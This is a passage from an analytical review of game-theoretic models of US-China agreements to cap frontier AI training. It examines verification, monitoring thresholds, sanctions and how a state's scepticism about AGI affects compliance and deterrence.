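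Patell and Guest suggest using computing power as a deposit. A state could keep many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the state broke its promise. This might suit a sceptical state that has no interest in AGI but wants AI for its factories and hospitals, since it could keep using the chips for that work.

Moving the chips abroad would also remove much of the means of cheating. If it cut a secret programme's chance of success by nine tenths, the hidden believer's expected prize would fall from 50 to 5, the same as the sincere sceptic's in the original example, and the light regime would deter it from cheating. A hidden believer might refuse the arrangement for that reason. If the doubting state accepted, the other side would be safer whatever that state really believed.

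Even this arrangement depends on verification, because a state can offer its chips as proof of indifference only if the other side can check that it has not kept a large stock at home. Patell and Guest describe the same problem for a promise not to build dangerous systems. To believe it, rivals would have to rule out systems they did not know about, which might require tracking large amounts of computing power inside the United States.

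Patell and Guest also consider a restrained state that may become aggressive before it gains the advantage. If the probability of that change is *p*, B holds back only when *p* is no greater than *c*/*V*<sub>B</sub>. If B would lose 20 from war and 100 from being exploited, it attacks once the chance of a change exceeds 20%, even though the original signal was sincere. A convincing demonstration that a government does not want AGI today has the same limitation, because the government may want it later.

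### Planning for a determined violator

The other side could instead design checks that don't depend on estimating what its rival believes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes this approach and assumes that a state may spend billions of dollars on defeating verification, on top of billions for the AI project itself. It asks readers to imagine the most capable state agencies working on chips they can physically access. It also warns against assuming that a government would be limited to the methods companies now choose for their low cost.

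This assumption affects what inspectors must watch. If an agreement banned large training runs, a violator might spread one across several sites with around 5,000 chips each, so even fairly small data centres might need monitoring. The study also favours tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres, because a determined state could hide AI chips among other computers.

The study aims to make violations much harder, for example by making a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long. A run that would have taken a month would then take over eight years. If checks also multiplied the cost of the secret programme in the example by 100, that cost would equal the whole prize. Cheating would then be unprofitable even for a state that was certain of AGI, so the other side would not need to know whether it faced a sceptic or a believer.

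According to the study, governments that think the catastrophic risks are fairly low may break an agreement, because whoever develops more capable AI keeps the benefits while everyone bears the risks. Each may then race even though all would prefer a joint halt.

Some Chinese scholars also want evidence that does not depend on trust. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy argues that rivals should not wait for trust before they cooperate. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) writes that, in Washington's view, a safety pledge without outside verification offers "scant reassurance, however sincere it may be". Beijing cannot separate tests based on American companies' closed models from the interests of those companies. Dong points out that Cold War arms control relied on seismic monitoring, satellites and inspections so that neither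 side had to depend on the other's good intentions.

Dong's proposals include tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about the model's weights or data. They mainly concern testing models before release and monitoring their use afterwards, so they do not amount to support for a cap on training. But Dong's reasoning applies to a sincere sceptic, whose honesty does not help if nobody can confirm it. The article also shows that people in the country most often described as sceptical of AGI do not necessarily expect their government's word to be enough.

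Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) also argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could make each country more confident that the other is keeping its commitments, and so widen the scope for cooperation. One of these Chinese and Western researchers, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had earlier argued, together with Kristy Loke, that China was not racing to AGI. A person can therefore believe that Beijing is sceptical about AGI and still see a need for ways to check its compliance.

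### When strict checks cost too much

Planning for a determined violator can make a useful agreement impossible. In the example, the strict regime's burden is only 5 greater than the light one's. If it were 30 greater, the strict regime would be worthwhile only when the chance of facing a hidden believer exceeded 43%, and if it were more than 70 greater, the strict regime would never be worthwhile. The burden includes any secrets the inspectors learn and whatever the other side must concede to get them admitted.

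A sceptical state might also refuse strict checks, leaving a choice between light checks and no agreement. Suppose that having no agreement would mean a loss of 40 for the other side, because dangerous development would continue. A light agreement would then be better than none if the chance of facing a hidden believer was below 57%. If that chance is 10%, the light agreement has an expected loss of 7. A negotiator would be right to insist on strict checks if the rival would accept them, but would give up a benefit of 33 if the rival refused.

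Waiting for a complete verification system would also leave both countries without a limit in the meantime. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* finds that most of the methods it surveys need years of research and development. Reliable ways for chips to report their own location are probably at least two years away. Physical inspections could start at once if governments were willing to admit inspectors.

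Weaker measures can still help, according to the study, especially in combination. If five checks each detected 30% of violations and failed independently of one another, together they would detect about 83%, just enough to deter the hidden believer in the example. But a secret stock of chips could defeat every check that covers only declared sites, and the combined rate would then be much lower.

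In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes a standard that requires more than promises but less than near-certain detection. Wagman considers perfect verification impossible and wants cheating to be detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that compliance makes strategic sense. The standard applies to both the United States and China. If Beijing restrained its developers while believing that American laboratories were secretly advancing, it would have strong reason to break the agreement.

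Patell and Guest similarly find that a rival is easier to reassure when it is uncertain and does not assume the worst. A government that suspects its rival of aggressive intentions may need only enough evidence to keep its fear below the point at which it would act. For a frontier limit, the need for checking similarly depends on how likely the professed sceptic is to be a hidden believer. The argument from private information shows only that the state's own declarations should not lower that estimate. A planner who treats every rival as a determined violator in effect sets the chance at 100%. A planner with good independent evidence of sincere doubt might set it at 3%, and in the example the strict regime would then cost more than it saved.

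## How one side's low valuation changes the incentives of both sides

Both arguments so far treat the sceptical state as a possible cheat, but under a frontier limit it must also watch its rival and respond to any cheating, and its doubts about AGI affect how it does this. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built a game in which each state has both roles. Gan gives the two states equal stakes, but the formulas can also be applied when one state cares much less than the other about winning.

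### The agreement game

The game models the decisions two governments make at one review date during a pause in frontier AI. The state that leads in AI proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower accepts, both pay for the monitoring in advance, and each then decides whether to pause or secretly advance. If only one advances, the monitoring may reveal this to the other, which can then restart its own development or stay paused.

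Each state values survival at *Y* and strategic control, the dominant position that advanced AI might bring, at a further *Z*. If both pause or both race, each can expect a share *χ* of that control. Developing AI costs *c* and pausing costs *d*. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value is *p*<sub>0</sub> if neither state races, *p*<sub>1</sub> if one does and *p*<sub>2</sub> if both do. In the baseline, *Y* = 1, *Z* = 4, *χ* = ½, *c* = 0.8, *d* = 0.2, *p*<sub>0</sub> = 10%, *p*<sub>1</sub> = 20% and *p*<sub>2</sub> = 40%. These inputs produce four payoffs.

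| Payoff | What happens | Formula | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C* (cooperation) | Both states pause | (1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)(*Y* + *χZ*) − *d* | 2.5 |
| *T* (breakout) | This state advances and its rival does not answer | (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(*Y* + *Z*) − *c* | 3.2 |
| *R* (race) | Both states advance | (1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)(*Y* + *χZ*) − *c* | 1.0 |
| *S* (waiting) | This state pauses while its rival advances | (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*Y* − *d* | 0.6 |

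The order of the baseline payoffs makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Each state prefers a mutual pause to a race, but without monitoring, each does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race, and each gets 1.0 instead of the 2.5 it would get from a mutual pause.

Monitoring changes this by giving the compliant state a chance to respond in time. Findings arrive at random, at an average rate of *m* a month, and a finding is useful only within the response window, *w*. Gan sets this window at 12 months for both states at the start of the pause, although it shrinks as computing power grows. The chance of catching a violator in time is *q* = 1 − *e*<sup>−*mw*</sup>. A violator that is caught ends up in a race and gets *R*, while one that escapes gets *T*. Cheating stops being worthwhile when (1 − *q*)*T* + *qR* is no greater than *C*, which requires a monitoring rate of at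 least

*m* = ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)] / *w*.

In the baseline, this rate is ln(2.2/1.5)/12, or 0.0319 findings a month. The average wait for a finding is then about 31 months, and the chance of catching a violation within the window is about 32%. That chance is enough to deter a violation because a successful breakout is worth only 0.7 more than cooperation, while getting caught leaves the violator 2.2 worse off than success.

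Monitoring also has an upper limit. Each state pays 27*m* and will not pay more than it gains from a pause compared with a race, so *m* can be at most (*C* − *R*)/27. In the baseline the gain is 1.5, of which 0.9 comes from the lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from saved development costs, so the limit is 0.0556 findings a month. An agreement is possible when the rate needed to deter both states is below the highest rate both will pay for, as it is here.

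Deterring a violation takes a much lower rate of findings than making sure that one would fail. At the deterrent rate, a state that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of success. By Gan's formula, reducing that chance to 10% would take 0.19 findings a month, over three times the rate either state would pay for.

The last condition is that the compliant state must want to restart after it catches a violation. By then the money for monitoring is gone, so it compares a race with waiting and restarts only if *R* is greater than *S*. In full, the condition is

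(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)*χZ* > *c* − *d* + (*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*Y*.

A side's threat to restart is credible if the control it can expect to win back by racing exceeds the extra cost of development plus the extra danger to everything else it values. In the baseline, the expected control is 1.2 and the combined cost and danger is 0.8, so the threat is credible.

Gan does not present any of these values as estimates and says no evidence guides the choice of *Y* and *Z*. The game shows how the conditions depend on one another, but its exact thresholds are not predictions.

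### Lowering one state's stake

Suppose the two states differ only in *Z*. With Gan's other inputs, the payoffs become *C* = 0.7 + 0.45*Z*, *T* = 0.8*Z* and *R* = −0.2 + 0.3*Z*, while *S* stays at 0.6. The next table and all later results that use a different *Z* or different risks are this reference's own calculations from Gan's formulas.

| Value of control (*Z*) | *C* | *T* | *R* | Detection needed to deter this state | Findings needed a month | Most it would pay for, to avoid a race | Would it restart after catching its rival? |
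|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 | 0.80 | 0.10 | none | 0 | 0.0389 | no |
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 0.40 | none | 0 | 0.0444 | no |
| 2.5 | 1.83 | 2.00 | 0.55 | 12% | 0.0107 | 0.0472 | no |
| 3 | 2.05 | 2.40 | 0.70 | 21% | 0.0192 | 0.0500 | yes |
| 4 (baseline) | 2.50 | 3.20 | 1.00 | 32% | 0.0319 | 0.0556 | yes |
| 8 | 4.30 | 6.40 | 2.20 | 50% | 0.0578 | 0.0778 | yes |

The low-temptation argument is right about the sceptical state's own behaviour. Below *Z* = 2, that state would comply without monitoring, because it would value a breakout less than a pause. At *Z* = 3, it needs about 60% as much monitoring as in the baseline.

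But the agreement also has to deter the convinced state, and the sceptic's low stake does not reduce that state's temptation to cheat. In Gan's game, one level of monitoring applies to both sides, so it must be high enough to deter the more tempted state. If the sceptic has *Z* = 3 and its rival has *Z* = 4, the agreement needs 0.0319 findings a month, the same as between two states with *Z* = 4. If the rival has *Z* = 8, the requirement rises to 0.0578. A treaty could instead set a separate level for each side, which would reduce the number of inspections needed on the sceptic's territory but not on the convinced state's.

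The sceptic also has less reason to pay. At *Z* = 3 it would fund at most 0.0500 findings a month, so an agreement with a rival at *Z* = 8 would fail even though that rival would pay for 0.0778. The convinced state could rescue the agreement by covering part of the sceptic's bill. Monitoring at 0.0578 findings a month costs each side 1.56, which is 0.21 more than the sceptic gains from the agreement, but the convinced state would have 0.54 left after paying its own share. Gan's game does not include such payments, but they would make sense because the state that believes in AGI has more to protect and can afford to pay more for the checks, including checks on itself.

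Gan also examines what happens when the states expect unequal shares of control. If the leader expects to win 60% of a contested race, the follower gains less from cooperating, its temptation rises, and the agreement becomes harder to sustain. When the values of *Z* are unequal, the temptation instead falls on the state with more to gain from cooperation, because that state also has much more to gain from a breakout.

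### A sceptic that would not respond

The most serious effect is that, below *Z* = 2.67, the sceptical state would rather keep waiting than restart development, even with clear proof that its rival was cheating. Joining a race would mean spending money and accepting more danger to compete for a prize it does not much want.

The convinced state can work this out too. If the sceptic will not respond, a convinced state that is caught cheating gets the same 3.2 as one that escapes detection, which is more than the 2.5 it gets by complying. More inspectors would not help, because being caught would have no consequences. In this example, the sceptic can be relied on to comply but does nothing to deter the convinced state from cheating.

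The limits on payment also need correcting below this point. The figure of 0.0389 findings a month for a sceptic at *Z* = 1 assumes that both states would race without an agreement. But this sceptic gets 0.6 by waiting and 0.1 by racing, so it would stay out and let its rival advance alone. Compared with that, a pause that held would gain the sceptic only 0.55, enough to fund about 0.0204 findings a month.

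The convinced state would have no reason to sign, because it could openly advance alone and get 3.2. The sceptic could offer trade or other benefits in return for a pause, but the pause would lower its rival's payoff by 0.7 and be worth only 0.55 to the sceptic. If the two payoffs are in comparable units, no offer would suit both. With a sceptic at *Z* = 2, the pause would be worth 1.0 and a bargain would be possible, but the convinced state would still have to lose the benefits if it cheated.

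A state with *Z* between 2 and 2.67 would cheat if nobody was watching, and it would not respond if a rival cheated.

A government that plays down AGI to obtain lighter inspections also suggests to its rival that it would let a violation pass. Suppose a convinced state at *Z* = 4 is unsure whether the sceptic would restart. Monitoring at 0.0556 findings a month, the most that the baseline states would accept, catches 49% of violations in time. That would deter the convinced state only if it saw at least a 65% chance that the sceptic would respond to the discovery. If it put the chance at 50%, deterrence would require 0.0843 findings a month.

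A weak response also deters less than a full one. If the sceptic has neglected frontier research for years, the convinced state might expect to win three quarters of control in a renewed race, but only half under a pause. Its race payoff would rise from 1.0 to 1.6, and the chance of detection needed to deter it would rise from 32% to 44%. That requires 0.0479 findings a month, but the convinced state now gains so little from the pause that it would accept a rate of only 0.0333. The sceptic would also need a *Z* above 5.3 to consider restarting worthwhile. This suggests that a sceptical state may need to keep some research capacity it does not otherwise want, so that its rival takes its threat seriously.

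If the convinced state fears AI enough, it will keep to a pause without being threatened. In the baseline, it puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if it advances alone. If it put that chance above 34%, it would prefer a pause even if it knew that nobody would respond to a breakout. Both states could then end up in what *The Manhattan Trap* calls a trust dilemma, where each wants to cooperate as long as the other does. With Gan's other inputs, lowering a state's *Z* alone never puts that state in this position, because it is tempted to cheat until *Z* falls below 2 but is willing to respond to cheating only when *Z* is at least 2.67.

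Fear of a race is less helpful on the compliant side, where it can weaken deterrence. Gan also runs the game with much higher risks, taken from a scenario in which a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather wait than respond to a breakout, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The leader's threat to respond becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. A government may thus fail to respond to a breakout either because it cares too little about winning or because it is too afraid of racing.

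Once the agreement has failed, the world can be safer if the sceptic doesn't respond. In Gan's baseline, the chance of catastrophe is 20% if one state advances alone and 40% if both do. A sceptic that refuses to restart avoids the more dangerous outcome, but its unwillingness to restart also makes the agreement more likely to fail in the first place.

### After detection

When the superpowers were discussing a ban on nuclear tests, the strategist Fred Iklé (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that inspectors alone could not make a treaty hold. He wrote that the risk of detection deters a potential violator only if the violator fears that the consequences will outweigh the gains. He considered four kinds of consequence: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without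 the treaty, and measures that go further.

Iklé developed the argument in his 1961 essay "After Detection—What?". Roberts (2001) writes in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* that later opponents of arms control often treated the title as a rhetorical question, but Iklé meant it to be answered. A government considering a violation studies both how to hide it and how the other side will react. If the government expects to discourage, evade or absorb that reaction, even a very high chance of detection will not stop it.

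Iklé distinguished restorative measures from punitive ones. Restorative measures put the injured state back where it would have been without the treaty, and Iklé thought they were a weak deterrent because the cheat either gets away with it or is no worse off than before. He summed up this bet as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Restarting development in Gan's game is a restorative measure, since a violator that is caught gets *R*, which is what it would have had without an agreement. The threat of restarting deters cheating in the baseline only because the violator also loses the benefits of the pause.

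Punitive measures would leave the violator worse off than if it had never signed. If getting caught reduced its payoff by a further 1.0, the monitoring needed in the baseline would fall from 0.0319 to 0.0206 findings a month. But Iklé warned that the injured state must be visibly ready to make a "double sacrifice", spending more on defence and accepting a greater risk of military competition. A sceptical state would find this hard to promise, because it would be making both sacrifices over a technology it thinks overrated.

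History gives some support to the idea that unequal stakes weaken enforcement. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) examines four cases of known violations: German rearmament under the Treaty of Versailles, a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, Iraq's weapons programmes after 1991 and North Korea's nuclear programme. In three of them, the violator generally cared far more about breaking the rules than the enforcers did about upholding them. By 1927, Britain and France were tired of enforcing Versailles. After a few years, several members of the UN Security Council wanted to return to normal and profitable relations with Iraq.

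The Krasnoyarsk case is the closest to Iklé's point. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted where the superpowers could put early-warning radars, and American officials had thought an illegal radar unlikely because they would almost certainly detect it. The Soviet Union built one anyway, expecting the American response to be tolerable. This was also the only one of the four violations that ended peacefully. Two American administrations demanded for more than six years that the Soviet Union dismantle the radar, and Koch and colleagues think it might have resisted longer if Mikhail Gorbachev had not come to power.

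Washington's persistence partly answers the problem of the indifferent sceptic. Koch and colleagues describe the American stake as compliance with arms control agreements, which could matter more to a government than the radar itself. A state that cares little about AGI may likewise care a great deal about whether its rival keeps its word, perhaps because it relies on other treaties with that rival. In Gan's game, a sceptic at *Z* = 1 would restart if it valued upholding the agreement for its own sake at 0.5 or more. Koch and colleagues chose only cases in which a violation took place, so their study cannot show how often such considerations prevent violations.

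Roberts found the same weakness in treaties with many members. Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian governments showed little interest in Iraq's, because the cheating did not threaten them. The sceptical state is in a similar position if it sees no threat in a rival's secret AGI project, but an agreement with only two main parties has no other equally powerful member to act in its place.

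### Could sanctions replace the threat to restart?

A sceptical state could answer a violation by cutting off trade, freezing assets or withdrawing from other agreements, rather than by racing. This may appeal to a government that values its economy more than AGI. But the state may be unable to make the penalty large enough, or unwilling to impose it.

If the sceptic never restarts, a convinced state at *Z* = 4 gains 0.7 by cheating before sanctions are counted, so the expected penalty must be at least 0.7. If detection were certain, sanctions that imposed a loss of 0.7 would be enough. At the 32% chance of detection that suffices in Gan's baseline, the loss would have to be 2.2, more than two thirds of what the state gets from a successful breakout. A sceptic at *Z* = 1 would fund only enough monitoring to catch 22% of violations, and the loss would then have to be about 3.2, which is everything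 its rival gets from the breakout. Sanctions can therefore replace the threat to restart, but they work best with more detection than that threat would need, and somebody else may have to pay for the extra monitoring.

The sceptic must also want to carry out the sanctions after the violation. Breaking off trade hurts both countries. If it forced the convinced state to stop its programme, the sceptic would recover the benefits of the pause, which are worth 0.55 to it at *Z* = 1 but only 0.1 at *Z* = 0. If the programme went ahead regardless, the sceptic would be harming itself without changing anything, and would need some other reason to continue the sanctions. According to Roberts, Iklé foresaw that the injured country might not want to endanger long-term policies that seemed more promising than responding to a violation that had already succeeded.

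Iklé also expected economic and political sanctions to affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and doubted that they would work without military measures. Later experience is mixed. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated for the United States during the North Korean nuclear crisis of the 1990s, said sanctions played a key role in getting North Korea to make the decisions the United States wanted. In 2001, Roberts cited this as a sign of progress since Iklé's day. But in 2018, Koch and colleagues listed the North Korean violations as unresolved. They concluded that the threat of military action may be the most effective inducement where compliance is hard to obtain.

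If a convinced state thinks AGI will decide its survival, ordinary sanctions may be too small to deter it from cheating. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that no realistic commitment between states can change their relative payoffs when survival is at stake. This is too strong if it means that penalties never matter, because even a very determined government weighs a certain loss against an uncertain gain. But the penalty needed to deter cheating grows with the prize. At *Z* = 8, sanctions would have to reduce the convinced state's payoff by 2.1 if detection were certain, and by 4.2 if the chance of detection were 50%.

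Sanctions that obstruct the programme avoid part of this problem because they do not require changing the violator's mind. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, aimed mainly at states outside the agreement. Controls on outsiders could matter a good deal when one party is sceptical, because the convinced state's best alternative to signing is to advance alone. If a chip shortage reduced the value of that alternative from 3.2 to below 2.5, the pause would become more attractive even without a credible threat to race.

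Only a state that controls part of the supply chain can use this method. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, so a sceptical government in Washington could put pressure on a convinced one in Beijing without restarting its own AGI research. A sceptical government in Beijing has no comparable control over American access to chips, and would have to use other forms of trade to apply pressure.

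Sanctions could also start too late. They take months to organise and longer to hurt, whereas the response window in Gan's example is a year at most. Automatic penalties agreed in advance would reduce the delay and give the sceptic less chance to decide that the violation was not worth a dispute.

### Doubting the danger as well as the prize

So far the sceptical state has doubted only the value of winning. If it also dismisses the danger, it has more reason to race, both in Gan's game and in the model of Roussel and colleagues. When a state assumes that all three chances of catastrophe are zero, it starts being tempted to cheat at *Z* = 1.2 instead of 2.

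A state at *Z* = 2 needs no monitoring if it accepts Gan's risks. If it sees no danger, a breakout is worth 2.2 to it and a pause 1.8, and deterring it takes a 40% chance of detection, or 0.0426 findings a month. That is more than Gan's baseline requires for a state with twice the stake. But a state that sees no danger would accept only 0.0222 findings a month, because the only benefit it gets from the pause is saved development costs. If its *Z* is above about 1.57, no level of monitoring would both deter it and be acceptable to it.

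A state that dismisses the danger of a race is more willing to restart one, so its threat to do so also becomes credible at *Z* = 1.2. That would make it better at deterring its rival from cheating, though it would be less reliable about keeping the agreement itself.

A state that doubts whether AGI will come falls between these cases. Suppose it accepts all of Gan's baseline values but assigns only a probability *b* to AGI being possible. If AGI is not possible, there is no control to win and no catastrophe, but the development costs are the same. The state is then tempted to cheat when *b* is above about 46% and willing to respond to a violation when *b* is above 60%. A government that puts *b* at 50% would need monitoring, though a 5% chance of detection would deter it. It would also be unwilling to act if it caught its rival cheating.

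These thresholds are high because development in Gan's example is expensive compared with the prize. A larger prize or a cheaper programme would lower both. But unless racing became much less dangerous, a side would still need a higher credence to respond than to cheat, because responding leads to a contested and riskier race, while a successful breakout brings the whole prize.

### A second model and its assumptions

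*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) contains another model, based on a proposal to build the checks into AI chips. A processor attached to each chip could prove what the chip has done or stop it from breaking agreed rules. To find out whether states would keep such an agreement, Aarne and Petrie ask when a secret violation would be worthwhile.

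They set the value of cooperation at 1 and give the value of winning a race as *U*(*W*). Both losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are worth 0. If *P*(*doom*) is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and *P*(*W*|*D*) is the chance that the first state to defect wins if there is no catastrophe, the agreement is stable when

*U*(*W*) × (1 − *P*(*doom*)) × *P*(*W*|*D*) < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that winning might be worth 1.5 times as much as cooperation and that the chance of catastrophe might be at least 10%. A state would then cheat only if it thought moving first gave it at least a 74% chance of winning. With fast detection, its chance of winning should stay closer to 50%, because the other side can respond before the cheater builds a lead. If winning is worth twice as much as cooperation, the threshold falls to 56%, and the agreement looks much more fragile.

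In the model, a sceptic has little reason to cheat. If it thinks winning is worth no more than 1.1 times as much as cooperation and accepts the 10% estimate of the risk, it would comply even if cheating guaranteed victory. A state that doubts the danger is more willing to cheat. If it puts *U*(*W*) at 1.5, lowering its estimate of the risk from 10% to zero reduces the chance of winning above which it would cheat from 74% to 67%.

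The model cannot show how a sceptic would affect the other side, because Aarne and Petrie assume that the players are alike and that the victim of a violation always abandons the agreement and races. If the victim is a sceptic that stays put, the first state to defect is almost sure to win. At a *P*(*W*|*D*) of 1, the left side of the inequality is 1.35 and the convinced state cheats. It would then take a risk of catastrophe above one in three to hold it back. (By the inequality, the risk that deters a state certain of winning is 1 − 1/*U*(*W*). Aarne and Petrie print it as 1/*U*(*W*), which is the same only when *U*(*W*) is 2.)

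One party's scepticism also affects Aarne and Petrie's choice between two kinds of agreement. Under a verification-based agreement, the chips report what they have done, and a state that learns of a violation can immediately return to unrestricted development. Under a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block prohibited work, and no state can change the rules alone. Aarne and Petrie think the first kind is probably more stable, because the second would leave the victim bound by the rules if its rival found a way round them. That advantage depends on the victim wanting to race. If a sceptical state would not, chips that prevent violations may protect it better than chips that report them, provided the restrictions are hard to bypass.

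Both models leave out things that could change these results. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably prefer defeat by a human rival to destruction by AI, so their model, which treats the two as equally bad, makes cooperation look somewhat safer than it is. Gan counts the money spent on monitoring but not the secrets that inspectors might learn, and a sceptic might value those secrets more than anything it gains from the limit. Findings in the game are also always true, whereas a sceptical government facing ambiguous evidence could easily persuade itself that nothing serious had happened.

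Gan also treats a follower's breakout as decisive once the follower passes the leader's frozen capability level. In the underlying simulation, a follower that secretly advances from the start of a 36-month pause does overtake the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first, in month 39.6. If all that matters is who reaches that level first, a convinced follower gains much less by cheating than *T* suggests, and the sceptical leader's failure to respond does less harm. The original result still holds if a temporary lead is enough to coerce or attack a rival.

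Repeated decisions might help more. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change the speed of their AI research at any moment, and think their results may also apply to the United States and China. A shared danger arises whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of progress in safety, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is intermediate, they may race or hold back. When it is high, always racing is no longer an equilibrium. A firm can even gain by pausing alone, because its rival also wants to avoid disaster.

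In that setting, a convinced state might hold back without a threat from the sceptic, but only if it thought the danger was high. The model assumes that both firms face the same known danger, so it does not cover a rivalry in which one government sees a serious risk and the other sees none. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest capabilities for a time, because a violator can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

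## Reasons to break frontier limits that do not depend on believing in AGI

A government that expects nothing from AGI may still have a motive to cheat. The calculations so far have included only one gain from cheating, which is AGI and the dominance it might bring. But a training run above the cap produces a model that may help with hacking, military planning, science or industry, even if AGI never follows. A government may also cheat because it expects its rival to, and companies or officials may break the limit without their leaders' knowledge.

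### What governments want from today's frontier models

The clearest evidence from 2026 concerns cyber operations. In April, Anthropic gave more than 40 organisations early access to Claude Mythos, a model that can find software vulnerabilities on its own, so they could strengthen their defences. TechSpot reports that these partners and others soon found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

Anthropic left China out of this programme. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports a June speech in which Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon". Zhou complained that American organisations could use it to scan Chinese systems for weaknesses, and wanted a Chinese equivalent as a "reciprocal strategic deterrence capability".

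Zhou sells cybersecurity and has a commercial reason to raise the alarm, but Chinese officials were worried too. *Китай дедалі більше хвилюється щодо ШІ-моделі Mythos перед самітом Трампа і Сі* (InternetUA, 2026), citing Bloomberg's sources, reported that officials in Beijing saw Mythos as a potential offensive weapon and questioned why Anthropic denied China access for ordinary purposes. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reported that in September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

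American agencies want these models as well. TechSpot relays a Financial Times report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations with help from half a dozen Anthropic engineers. It was unclear whether this included live operations, but a person close to the arrangement thought Mythos would help the agency break into Chinese and Iranian networks, among others. An executive order President Trump signed in June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, put the NSA's director in charge of deciding which models' cyber capabilities were advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other partners. By August, a senior NSA official wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all'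 AI models, top official says*).

None of this interest depends on a forecast of AGI, though some of the military value is still a prediction. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, warned in June that frontier models could reshape cyber operations within months. By September, Martin had found record numbers of vulnerability reports but no matching rise in attacks.

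There is less evidence in other fields. Chen listed AI's effect on military operations among China's concerns, but Martin's account gives no details. In industry, a country may not need the best model. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reported in May that the top American models scored 79.2% on a test of real programming tasks and the top Chinese models 78.8%. The gap was wider on expert-level work. A cap that let China keep its existing models might therefore do little harm to its software companies at first, while leaving its intelligence agencies without a model as capable as Mythos.

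### Returns that arrive before AGI

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, shows how such benefits affect a race between two countries. In each round, each country chooses either a baseline pace of development or a faster one that gives less attention to risk. With probability *p*, neither develops AGI, and both collect interim returns on their investment and play again. Otherwise, the country that gets AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either country accelerated, both also lose *c*, because hurried development is more dangerous. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a probability *x*, below one half, of getting AGI first.

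There are four possible interim returns. (The letters are RAND's and have no connection with those in the earlier models.)

- *C* goes to each country if both keep to the baseline.
- *D* goes to each country if both accelerate.
- *F* goes to a country that accelerates alone.
- *E* goes to a country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates.

If its rival is holding back, a country does better to hold back too when

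((1 − *p*) / *p*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*.

The left side contains everything to do with AGI, which is the better chance of winning the prize minus the added danger. It approaches zero as *p* approaches 1, so a state that thinks AGI is very unlikely in any given round decides almost entirely by comparing *C*, the return from holding back, with *F*, the return from accelerating alone.

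The next table applies the formula to illustrative values of *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 30%. It gives the extra interim return per round, *F* − *C*, above which a country does better by accelerating alone. A negative figure means the country accelerates unless holding back returns at least that much more per round than accelerating.

| Chance of AGI in each round | Hurried AGI costs each country 30 | Hurried AGI costs each country 10 |
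|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14 | −6 |
| 10% | 1.6 | −0.7 |
| 1% | 0.14 | −0.06 |

In the right-hand column, where the prize outweighs the danger, doubt about AGI makes a country easier to restrain, which fits the low-temptation argument. In the left-hand column, doubt has the opposite effect. There, a country that sees a 50% chance of AGI in each round would turn down an extra return of 13 because it fears a disaster, while a country that sees a 1% chance would accelerate for an extra 0.2. Where fear of AGI keeps governments within the limit, a government that doubts AGI will cross it for a much smaller practical benefit.

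The game is about the pace of development, so it does not include a treaty with inspectors. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards. But the condition depends only on one country's payoffs, so it still applies to a sceptic whose rival sees different risks and rewards.

Abraham and colleagues then let each country punish a violation by accelerating permanently. When *p* is close to 1, this threat can sustain the agreement as long as *C* is greater than *D*, meaning that both countries earn more when both hold back than when both accelerate. This condition is plausible for hacking, where one side's gain is largely the other's loss, but less so for science and industry, where both could prosper from better models. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes that its signatories expect unrestricted development to bring a large and lasting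 rise in economic growth. A government that expected this growth and saw no danger in AGI would welcome the end of the agreement, so threatening to end it would not deter that government from cheating.

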